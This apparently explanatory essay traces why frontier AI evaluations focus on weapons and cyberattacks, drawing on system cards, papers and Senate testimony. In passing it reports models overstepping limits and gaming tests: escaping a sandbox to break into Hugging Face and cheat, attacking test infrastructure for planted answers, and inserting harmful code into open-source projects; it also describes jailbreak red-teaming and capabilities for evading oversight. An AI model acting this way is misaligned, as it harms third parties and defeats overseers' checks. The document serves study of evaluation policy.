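# Why frontier AI evaluations centre on weapons and cyberattacks: the policy history since 2023

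## What do frontier model evaluations test, and how dominant are weapons and cyber?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is one example. It writes software, answers medical questions and browses the web. Developers test such models before release and publish the results in a document called a system card or model card. Government institutes and private firms also run some of the tests. The tests cover a wide range of harms, including political bias and bad answers to suicidal users, but two questions get unusual weight: whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and whether it could break into computer systems.

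### Basic terms

CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and threats, but most CBRN testing concerns biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists ten evaluations under biological and chemical capability, and all ten are biological. OpenAI uses the biological results for both categories because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. Its severe-risk categories do not include nuclear or radiological weapons.

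A technology is dual-use when it has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. The term comes from export control and the life sciences, and in 2023 an American executive order used it in a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". One of OpenAI's ten evaluations tests a dual-use skill with adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. The model receives 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, with measurements of how well each one packages genetic material, and must predict the results for 1,100 others. A model that did this well would save medical researchers a great deal of trial and error, but OpenAI also treats the skill as a rough proxy for the ability to design dangerous biological agents.

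In red-teaming, people systematically try to make a system fail or cause harm. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had four private organisations search for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI told the testers which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt so they could target the weak points. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, regardless of what users ask it to do. OpenAI, for example, gives its models 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote the questions for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, while Astra scored 55.8%.

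Evaluators speak of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the tools they would otherwise have, because a high score alone does not show that a model makes anyone more dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that a model can supply some of what an actor lacks, such as knowledge or troubleshooting. It can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. The measured uplift therefore depends on which step researchers choose to measure. Musheno cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, where access to mid-2025 models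 made no significant difference to finishing a multi-stage task.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what it refuses

Developers run three kinds of test, and much confusion about "safety testing" comes from treating them as one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) separates them into "dual-use capabilities", "concerning propensities" and "abuse potential". OpenAI's results for Astra on cyberattacks show how much the three can differ, even within one subject.

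Capability tests measure what the model can do when it tries. ExploitBench contains 41 known security flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and the model must turn each flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reports a full score for Astra but warns that the model may have memorised some of these old flaws in training. Memorisation is less likely to explain the result of another test, because the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, but no advice. After 29 hours, the model had found the flaws and chained them into an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to make the attack work on the official release.

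Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI took very difficult hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment, which a model could reach only by attacking a system outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a simulated exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside parties, such as inserting harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

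Refusal tests measure whether a model refuses requests that its developer's policy prohibits. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile prompts about cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

The three kinds of test also interfere with one another. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how behind biological weapons, and uses an expert score of 80% as its warning line. Astra answered 63.3% correctly, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%, above the warning line.

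Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous without behaving badly, because it may do what a malicious user asks. In July 2026, OpenAI models showed both dangerous capability and bad behaviour during a cyber-capability test. They escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to obtain information that would help them cheat.

### Three system cards from late 2026

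Page counts give a crude first measure of how much of this activity goes to weapons and cyber. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives comparable counts for the card Anthropic published with Claude 4 a year earlier.

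| Part of the card | Claude 4, 2025 (122 pages) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 (about 210 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks, including weapons, cyber and autonomy | 36 | 45 |
| Everyday harms, such as harmful requests and bias | 10.5 | 18 |
| Alignment, such as deception and sabotage | 29 | 49 |

The newer card has 45 pages on severe risks, including 16 on chemical and biological weapons and 14 on cyber. Together, those two subjects take up 30 pages, compared with 18 for all the everyday harms, which include child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias, social stereotypes and elections. Privacy has no heading. The largest safety topic by length is alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Severe risks took up a smaller share of the 2026 card (about 21%) than of the 2025 one (about 30%), while everyday harms stayed near 9%.

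Weapons and cyber dominate much more clearly in Anthropic's decisions. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also found that the model had stronger overall cyber skills than any it had released before. Because of these two risks alone, it released the model in two versions. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and only vetted people and organisations may use it directly.

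The everyday-harm results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic reported this, noted that safety instructions on its own website improved the results, and released the model. Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently depending on the subject. On biology, it was unsure whether the model fell short of its next capability threshold (a level of ability, named in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards), and it kept the biological safeguards from the previous model. On political influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and no longer separated strong models from weak ones. But biology has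 better tests partly because developers have spent years building them.

OpenAI's card for Astra, published two days after Anthropic's, leans further towards severe risks. By a rough count, two-fifths of the main text covers biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, the ability to improve AI systems, and the safeguards that follow from the ratings in these areas. Alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning take up nearly as much. The section on ordinary disallowed requests, which includes self-harm, violence and the protection of teenagers, takes up about 4%, though mental health also appears elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary of the launch in seven points, puts the cyber rating first and the results on everyday high-risk conversations last.

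OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber, its first model at that level, and "High" for biology and chemistry. Because of these ratings, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, added monitoring, and required a set of alignment tests that could block the model's use even inside the company. It also limited what the general public can do with the model. Astra completes 2.4% of test requests to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw under ordinary access, and 92% under a programme for vetted security workers. When OpenAI added two smaller models later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it rated them High rather than Critical for cyber and gave them the previous generation's safeguards. Everyday harms have no comparable rating scale. OpenAI mentions a "safety bar" for model behaviour on requests involving these harms, so some minimum standard exists, but it publishes no score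 below which it would delay a release.

The third card, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), accompanied an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download and run. Its safety chapter covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control (a model acting outside human oversight) and cyber offence, with separate sections for child safety and general safety evaluations. But the safety result in the abstract is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. This emphasis makes sense for an open model. Once the files are public, Reflection can no longer place its own filters between the model and every user, or reserve a stronger version for vetted users, so safety depends much more on the refusals trained into the model.

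So everyday harms are tested, usually through refusal tests that lead to adjustments but do not decide whether a model is released. The weapons and cyber results shape the product, even for people with no interest in either. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its safeguards now diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to improve how it handled requests to interpret laboratory results and understand symptoms, among others.

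### How the industry defines the activity

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* defines these assessments as procedures for finding out whether a model's abilities could make severe harms more likely, "especially those related to national security". It names CBRN weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research as typical subjects, and adds that some developers also test for deception. Its opening summary uses a broader phrase, "public safety and security", but the document lists bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, which policy documents usually call societal risks, under neither phrase. National security also appears in developers' own documents. xAI, for example, gives protecting "national security interests" as one purpose of its training against misuse, alongside preventing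 injury to people and property.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to carry out an assessment. A developer can compare a new model with an older one that it already considers safe. It can test for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as competence in a wet laboratory. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack by having novices attempt the steps with and without the model, which is the most direct measure of uplift and also the most expensive. In the Forum's account, developers first choose broad risk domains, then work with specialists on detailed scenarios and base the tests on those scenarios. Even good tests of how dangerous a model is within a domain cannot show whether developers chose the right domains.

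The lists are very similar across companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory treatment of misalignment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation in its dual-use assessment, and includes separate tests for malicious use and loss of control. Google DeepMind bases its choice on evidence, citing "early research" into where severe risk was most likely to arise, while the Forum's definition appeals to national security. These reasons are compatible, and there may be others that no company would put in a system card, such as which harms are easy to test or which experts helped write the first lists. How much did evidence, security priorities and other factors each contribute to putting weapons and cyberattacks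 at the top?

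## Which risks were on the list before governments took it up?

Export-control officials were using the term "dual-use" long before anyone tested a chatbot for weapons knowledge. They applied it to goods such as certain chemicals and nuclear equipment, many of which need an export licence. Biologists took up the term for research that could help to cause disease as well as prevent it. A much-debated case is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat. Testing a model before release is similar to the checks officials make before a shipment leaves the country and the risk assessments some biologists make before publishing a paper.

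In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described AI as a whole as dual-use. They admitted that the term fits loosely, because AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, which can be used for both harmless and harmful tasks. Officials can list controlled chemicals, but it is hard to see what an equivalent list for intelligence would contain. They also advised caution about copying export controls, which had caused difficulties with cryptography, another technology that consists of algorithms and runs on ordinary computers.

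*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, a security company and OpenAI, among other places. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. The digital threats were close to what developers test now: automated discovery of software flaws, automated hacking, and phishing messages tailored to each victim. The physical threats involved drones, robots and self-aiming rifles, and the political ones covered surveillance and disinformation. None of the scenarios involved AI helping someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent. Chemical, biological and nuclear technology came up mainly as precedents for governing AI.

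Of the two categories that lead today's tests, only cyberattacks had a firm place on the list in 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, cited no publicly documented attack that had used AI, only experiments by security researchers.

The report covered only deliberate attacks. It excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and races between developers that erode safety, though it called such threats "real, important, and urgent". It also excluded algorithmic bias, which is unintentional and which, according to the report, had so far received more attention than malicious use.

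### GPT-4 and its twelve risk areas

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve risk areas, in this order: hallucinations (plausible false statements), harmful content, bias and unequal quality of service, disinformation, weapons proliferation, privacy, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviours (such as seeking power), interactions with other systems, economic impacts, acceleration (a faster and less careful race between developers), and overreliance by users. OpenAI did not present this as a ranking, and it conceded that any such list favours "some perspectives and framings". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reprints the card, and its introduction has a shorter list of the risks, with bias first and proliferation last.

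More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI explore these areas. It began recruiting them in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, from fields that included fairness, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI says its reasons for choosing these fields included risks already observed in AI systems and growing user interest in certain subjects. It does not say which of these led it to recruit nuclear specialists. It picked individuals for their research or experience, and acknowledged that this favoured highly educated people, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought its recruiting had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

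That admission is direct evidence that the participants influenced the list. But it applies to all twelve areas, and academics and AI firms in 2022 were concerned about bias as well as bioweapons.

The Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that they were largely based in the United States and Europe, and that the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo was the only African tester. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours in total, across a dozen subjects. Several people from security policy also commented on drafts of the card. They included Paul Scharre and Haydn Belfield, who had both co-written the 2018 report, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the American military.

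### What the testers found on weapons and cyber

The weapons tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took its definition of dual-use from the US Department of Commerce's guidance on export licences, and its definition of proliferation from NATO. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, Gaulkin (2023) suggested that no Silicon Valley company had cited the NATO definition in a product announcement before. These definitions suggest that OpenAI approached the subject through the concepts of arms control months before any government asked it to.

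The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours without loss of accuracy, and the testers expected it to be most useful to people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague, impractical or inaccurate to use, and longer answers had more errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough for proliferation, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

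This was an early, informal test of uplift. OpenAI does not say how many questions or testers there were, and Gaulkin reports that nobody compared the speeds rigorously. One of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with the model, mostly on a version without safety training. She told Gaulkin, "I didn't think it was that scary". John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who had not taken part, doubted that looking things up was the main obstacle to acquiring such weapons, though he worried about the time a model could save.

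The chemistry results are harder to interpret because accounts of them differ. According to OpenAI, the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But the chemical engineer Andrew White told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, and that it had found a place to make the compound once plug-ins connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers. Murgia does not report that anyone checked whether the compound would work. OpenAI describes a similar exercise in which a tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and, using a leukaemia drug as a harmless starting point, found modified compounds for sale. OpenAI listed this under "interactions with other systems", not under weapons. The difference between the two accounts may therefore be whether the model had tools.

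On cybersecurity, the outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but did poorly at turning them into working attacks. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a target, exploiting a flaw or moving through a network. It wrote realistic phishing emails when the tester supplied background on the victim, but was poor at identifying targets by itself. Kahn was more struck by the model's cyber abilities. She told Murgia she had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems.

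These results did not show that GPT-4 was most dangerous in weapons and cyber. OpenAI used stronger language about disinformation, and judged that the model could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. The findings on bias were also fairly clear. Roya Pakzad, a human-rights researcher, tested the model in English and Farsi. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions, and more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

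The everyday harms were also better measured. OpenAI had built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. It reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding one kind of hallucination and 29 points higher at avoiding another. It published no comparable score for weapons or cyberattacks. The many biology and hacking tests in the system cards of 2026 came later, so they cannot explain why developers first chose those subjects.

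### The nine capabilities of May 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed a new class of tests two months after GPT-4's release and two months before the White House announced its first voluntary commitments from AI companies. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for leading developers: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities, policy institutes and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had tested GPT-4's ability to copy itself and acquire resources and found the model ineffective at both.

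Five of the new paper's authors had also worked on the 2018 report, and another, Noam Kolt, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. The authors also credited discussions at two events in February 2023, one of them a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. Because of this overlap, the 2018 report, the GPT-4 card and the new paper are not three independent judgements about which risks matter most.

Shevlane and colleagues observed that existing tests measured bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the copying of protected text, but very few looked for harm on an extreme scale. They suggested that "extreme" could mean tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. It could also mean severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a marked decline in the quality of public debate, or the widespread disempowerment of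 publics and governments. To show that researchers took such outcomes seriously, they cited a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That result is a reason to look for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show which ones to test for.

Their table names nine dangerous capabilities:

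- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and avoiding detection.
- **Deception:** constructing believable falsehoods and keeping track of what to conceal.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
- **Political strategy:** planning how to gain and use political influence.
- **Weapons acquisition:** getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological weapons.
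- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles.
- **AI development:** building new AI systems or making existing ones more dangerous.
- **Situational awareness:** recognising whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use.
- **Self-proliferation:** escaping its local environment, earning money and running copies of itself or other AI systems.

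The authors said that the list was not exhaustive and that most of its entries were offensive capabilities. Others, such as situational awareness, would help a model evade human oversight. They left out general skills such as browsing the internet, even though an attacker might need them.

"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. This assumption makes evaluation much simpler, because evaluators only have to test whether the model has the skills to attack a power grid, for example, without estimating how many people want to attack one or how often they would succeed. It also means that a positive result is not an estimate of risk, since the harm may still be very unlikely.

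The draft EU AI Act, by contrast, attached its "high-risk" label to particular applications of AI, so the rules depended on where someone used a system. Shevlane and colleagues thought regulators needed this kind of assessment too, but their paper dealt with the risk that a model with dangerous capabilities could cause harm even in a setting that looked safe.

They set aside two kinds of risk, though they called both important. One was the risk that a model performs an important task incompetently, for which they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness would be most relevant. The other was structural risk, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. They wrote that testing a model "sheds less light on these risks" because so much depends on factors outside the model.

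### What dropped out between the two lists

The reasons in the right-hand column are inferences from the scope Shevlane and colleagues set, because they did not go through OpenAI's categories one by one.

| GPT-4 system card | Closest match among the nine capabilities |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | None; tests of truthfulness already existed |
| Harmful content | None; tests of toxicity already existed |
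| Bias and unequal quality of service | None; tests of gender and racial bias already existed |
| Disinformation | Persuasion and manipulation; political strategy |
| Weapons proliferation | Weapons acquisition |
| Privacy | None |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber-offence |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Deception; long-horizon planning; situational awareness; self-proliferation |
| Interactions with other systems | None, though the authors advise testing models with tools attached |
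| Economic impacts | None; largely structural |
| Acceleration | None; largely structural |
| Overreliance | None; depends heavily on users |

Four of OpenAI's twelve areas clearly match eight of the nine capabilities. The ninth, AI development, is related to OpenAI's worry about acceleration, but it concerns the model's skill at building AI, whereas OpenAI meant rivalry between companies and countries.

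The eight areas without a match did not all drop out for the same reason. Bias was easy enough to test, as the paper noted, but it dropped out because the paper was concerned with harm on a much larger scale and other researchers were already measuring bias. Economic impacts dropped out because testing a model cannot measure them. Mass job losses could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would meet the paper's own definition of extreme, but how many people a model will put out of work depends on employers, wages, laws and what other technology is available.

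A list of risks built around what a model test can measure will tend to favour discrete offensive skills. To test for cyber-offence, an evaluator can give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether its attack works. Weapons are harder to test, because no responsible evaluator would carry out a model's instructions in full, but a specialist can still mark the model's answers to questions. Social harms can be tested this way only after someone has reduced them to a skill. Google DeepMind, for example, was working on a test of manipulation called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The test may measure something real about manipulation, but getting someone to say a word is very different from causing the decline in public debate that the paper counted as an extreme risk.

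The line between structural risks and other risks was also less sharp than it looks. A biological attack depends on factors outside the model too, including materials, equipment, and people who want to carry it out. OpenAI had made this point about GPT-4 when it described information as one of several ingredients of proliferation. The difference is one of degree, and Shevlane and colleagues worded their exclusion of structural risks to reflect that. But evaluators could test a model's contribution to a weapon without testing the other ingredients, and nobody had a similar way to isolate its contribution to unemployment or to a race between companies.

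"Model evaluation for extreme risks" concentrates on what model testing can do, but it warns that tests will miss some risks, that people might trust the results too much, and that developers need other ways to identify danger. It also includes some capabilities that are hard to test. It predicts that alignment evaluations, which look for harmful tendencies in the model itself, will be the hardest to build, but still makes them half of its proposal.

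The paper proposed that developers and governments use the test results to help decide whether to train a model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it, and suggested that regulators might eventually require outside audits. This plan favours risks that have a test, because the paper offers little detail on how structural risks would enter those decisions.

Testability helps to explain how twelve areas became nine capabilities, but not why weapons and cyber later became more prominent than the other seven. The paper's abstract gave offensive cyber capabilities and strong manipulation skills as its two examples and did not mention weapons. In 2024 OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk still included persuasion, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) records a rating of borderline medium for persuasion before safeguards, and low for the other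 three. These ratings make it hard to argue that weapons and cyber became prominent because of high scores on the early tests, though they do not prove that persuasion was the greater danger, since a "medium" in one category need not represent the same amount of harm as a "medium" in another.

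## What evidence did decision-makers have in 2023?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created the legal category of "dual-use foundation model". By then, the public evidence that AI could help someone build a weapon came mostly from a few short demonstrations and a study that Anthropic had published only in summary. Nearly all of it concerned chemistry and biology. Officials also received private briefings, so they may have known more than outsiders can check.

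### Demonstrations in chemistry and biology

The oldest demonstration used drug discovery software, not a chatbot. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recounts how a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against weapons of mass destruction invited his company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how others might misuse AI for drug discovery. The team had never considered the question. Its software proposed molecules for new medicines and gave lower scores to any that looked toxic. As a thought experiment, the team made the software favour toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

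The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software. Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so the experiment did not show how poisonous they would be. It also relied on specialised software used by professional molecule designers, so it gives little idea of what a general-purpose chatbot could do for an amateur.

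Security officials took an interest in the paper anyway. On 24 March 2022, King's College London, one co-author's university, published *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, a news item about the paper. Ekins lists a contact that month with the White House science office and the National Security Council, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. Later in 2022 he spoke to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and by telephone to the FBI.

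Evidence about chatbots came after GPT-4 was released. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without a scientific background, joined by some instructors, worked in three groups of three or four people, and each group asked GPT-4 and several other chatbots to guide it through planning a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that specialists regard as potential pandemic threats and pointed the students to published laboratory protocols. They also suggested where to get materials and expert help, and they refused none of one group's requests.

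Soice and colleagues described their study as a qualitative classroom exercise without repeated prompts or detailed records. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk. They could also use search engines on their own devices, and no group worked without chatbots, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added.

The paper's conclusions went well beyond this. Its abstract says the results suggest that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. The paper later concedes that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. None of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one, and the chatbots had overlooked an important obstacle with one of them. The paper attributes this failure mainly to the limits of public knowledge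 about dangerous viruses and says the chatbots themselves performed well.

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who conceived the exercise, was also the last-named author of a second paper, published in October. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave hackathon participants two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, one of which had been further trained to remove its refusals. Participants were told to use clearly malicious prompts to find out how to obtain and release a historical pandemic virus. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well the developers had safeguarded them.

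Esvelt also took part in a demonstration for officials. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), in 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. He put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes, and a colleague took them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. The colleague was probably Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, because Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him entering the White House grounds with such a box. In April 2026 The New York Times dated the demonstration to "nearly three years ago", so officials probably saw it before Biden signed the order. However, Esvelt knew which questions to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, and a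 novice might not have been able to do either.

### Anthropic's study and Amodei's forecast

Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, also worked on a more systematic study for Anthropic, which the company summarised in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July. Over six months, biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's model without the monitoring that protects the public version. They found that models at the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed information at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but more frequent in some, and there were signs that larger models did better.

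Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than they could with the internet alone, and do some things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It did not publish the questions, the scores or the areas in which the model did well, because it considered the details highly sensitive. That was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders could not check the conclusion.

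In December, five weeks after the order, Casagrande (2023) made more of the method public in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. His team had written several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right at least once. A novice, unlike an expert, may not be able to pick the correct answer out of ten.

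Casagrande's team also ran more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse, though Casagrande gave no scores. This was the closest any of these studies came to measuring a trend.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, the day before the company's summary came out. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped AI risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks, already present or imminent, were bias, privacy, copyright, factual errors and misinformation. The medium-term risk, two to three years away, was misuse of AI's growing skill in science and engineering. The long-term risks came from highly autonomous systems and included, at the extreme, a threat to humanity as a whole. He asked the senators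 to concentrate on the medium term.

He testified that some steps towards a biological weapon required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. He said existing models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably", and showed "the first, nascent signs of risk". He said "a straightforward extrapolation" to models two to three years later suggested a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers added safeguards. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

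The extrapolation drew on a rough formula for AI progress. Amodei measured a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew two- to fivefold each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency roughly doubled every year. Together, these estimates imply about 6- to 20-fold growth a year, or 32- to 8,000-fold growth over two to three years. But Amodei gave no rule for predicting from this growth which missing steps a model could fill in, and a model with a thousand times the training resources might still lack a skill that nobody has written down.

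Amodei wanted testing to give top priority to national security risks, "such as misuse of biology, cybersystems, or radiological materials", because of "the mix of imminence and severity of threat". He said tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. By his own account, the short-term harms were more imminent than biological misuse, and the worst long-term risks were more severe. Biological misuse came first only when he combined imminence and severity, and he did not explain how much weight each should have.

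Amodei and Anthropic also gave reasons that did not depend on how dangerous the models were. Amodei thought policymakers could best approach the long-term risks by treating nearer risks as practice. Anthropic noted that national security was an area "that governments are naturally familiar with", which made it easier for companies and officials to work together.

### How the senators responded

Bartz covered the hearing for Reuters in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Senators from both parties were alarmed, but their concerns were broader than the headline suggests.

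Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, spoke of "pandemic-grade viruses" in his opening statement and told the witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares. He said the worst biological dangers were two years away and added that the time might be shorter. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that he later imagined a superhuman AI that would decide by itself to develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. Amodei, who had distinguished misuse by people from the dangers of autonomous systems, replied that he expected the biological risks in two to three years and the risks from truly autonomous models some time after that, though perhaps not long after. But Blumenthal's first question to the witnesses was about elections, and his opening statement also described job losses as potentially "one of the worst nightmares".

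Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, listed his priorities as "workers; kids; consumers; and national security", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record. He spent his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic and the power of large technology companies. In his second round he turned to national security, but he asked about Chinese components and how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the chip supply. He then raised the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing text for OpenAI.

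The other senators who spoke in the first round raised different concerns. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about faked election videos and scams that imitate a relative's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked about privacy and the livelihoods of musicians.

The two leaders' publicity was similar. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions big technology companies, supply chains and offshored jobs. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* begins its account of the questioning with election security. Amodei had given the senators a ranking with biology at the top, but most of them kept their own priorities. The hearing is therefore poor evidence that pressure from Congress put weapons first.

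### Thinner evidence on cyberattacks

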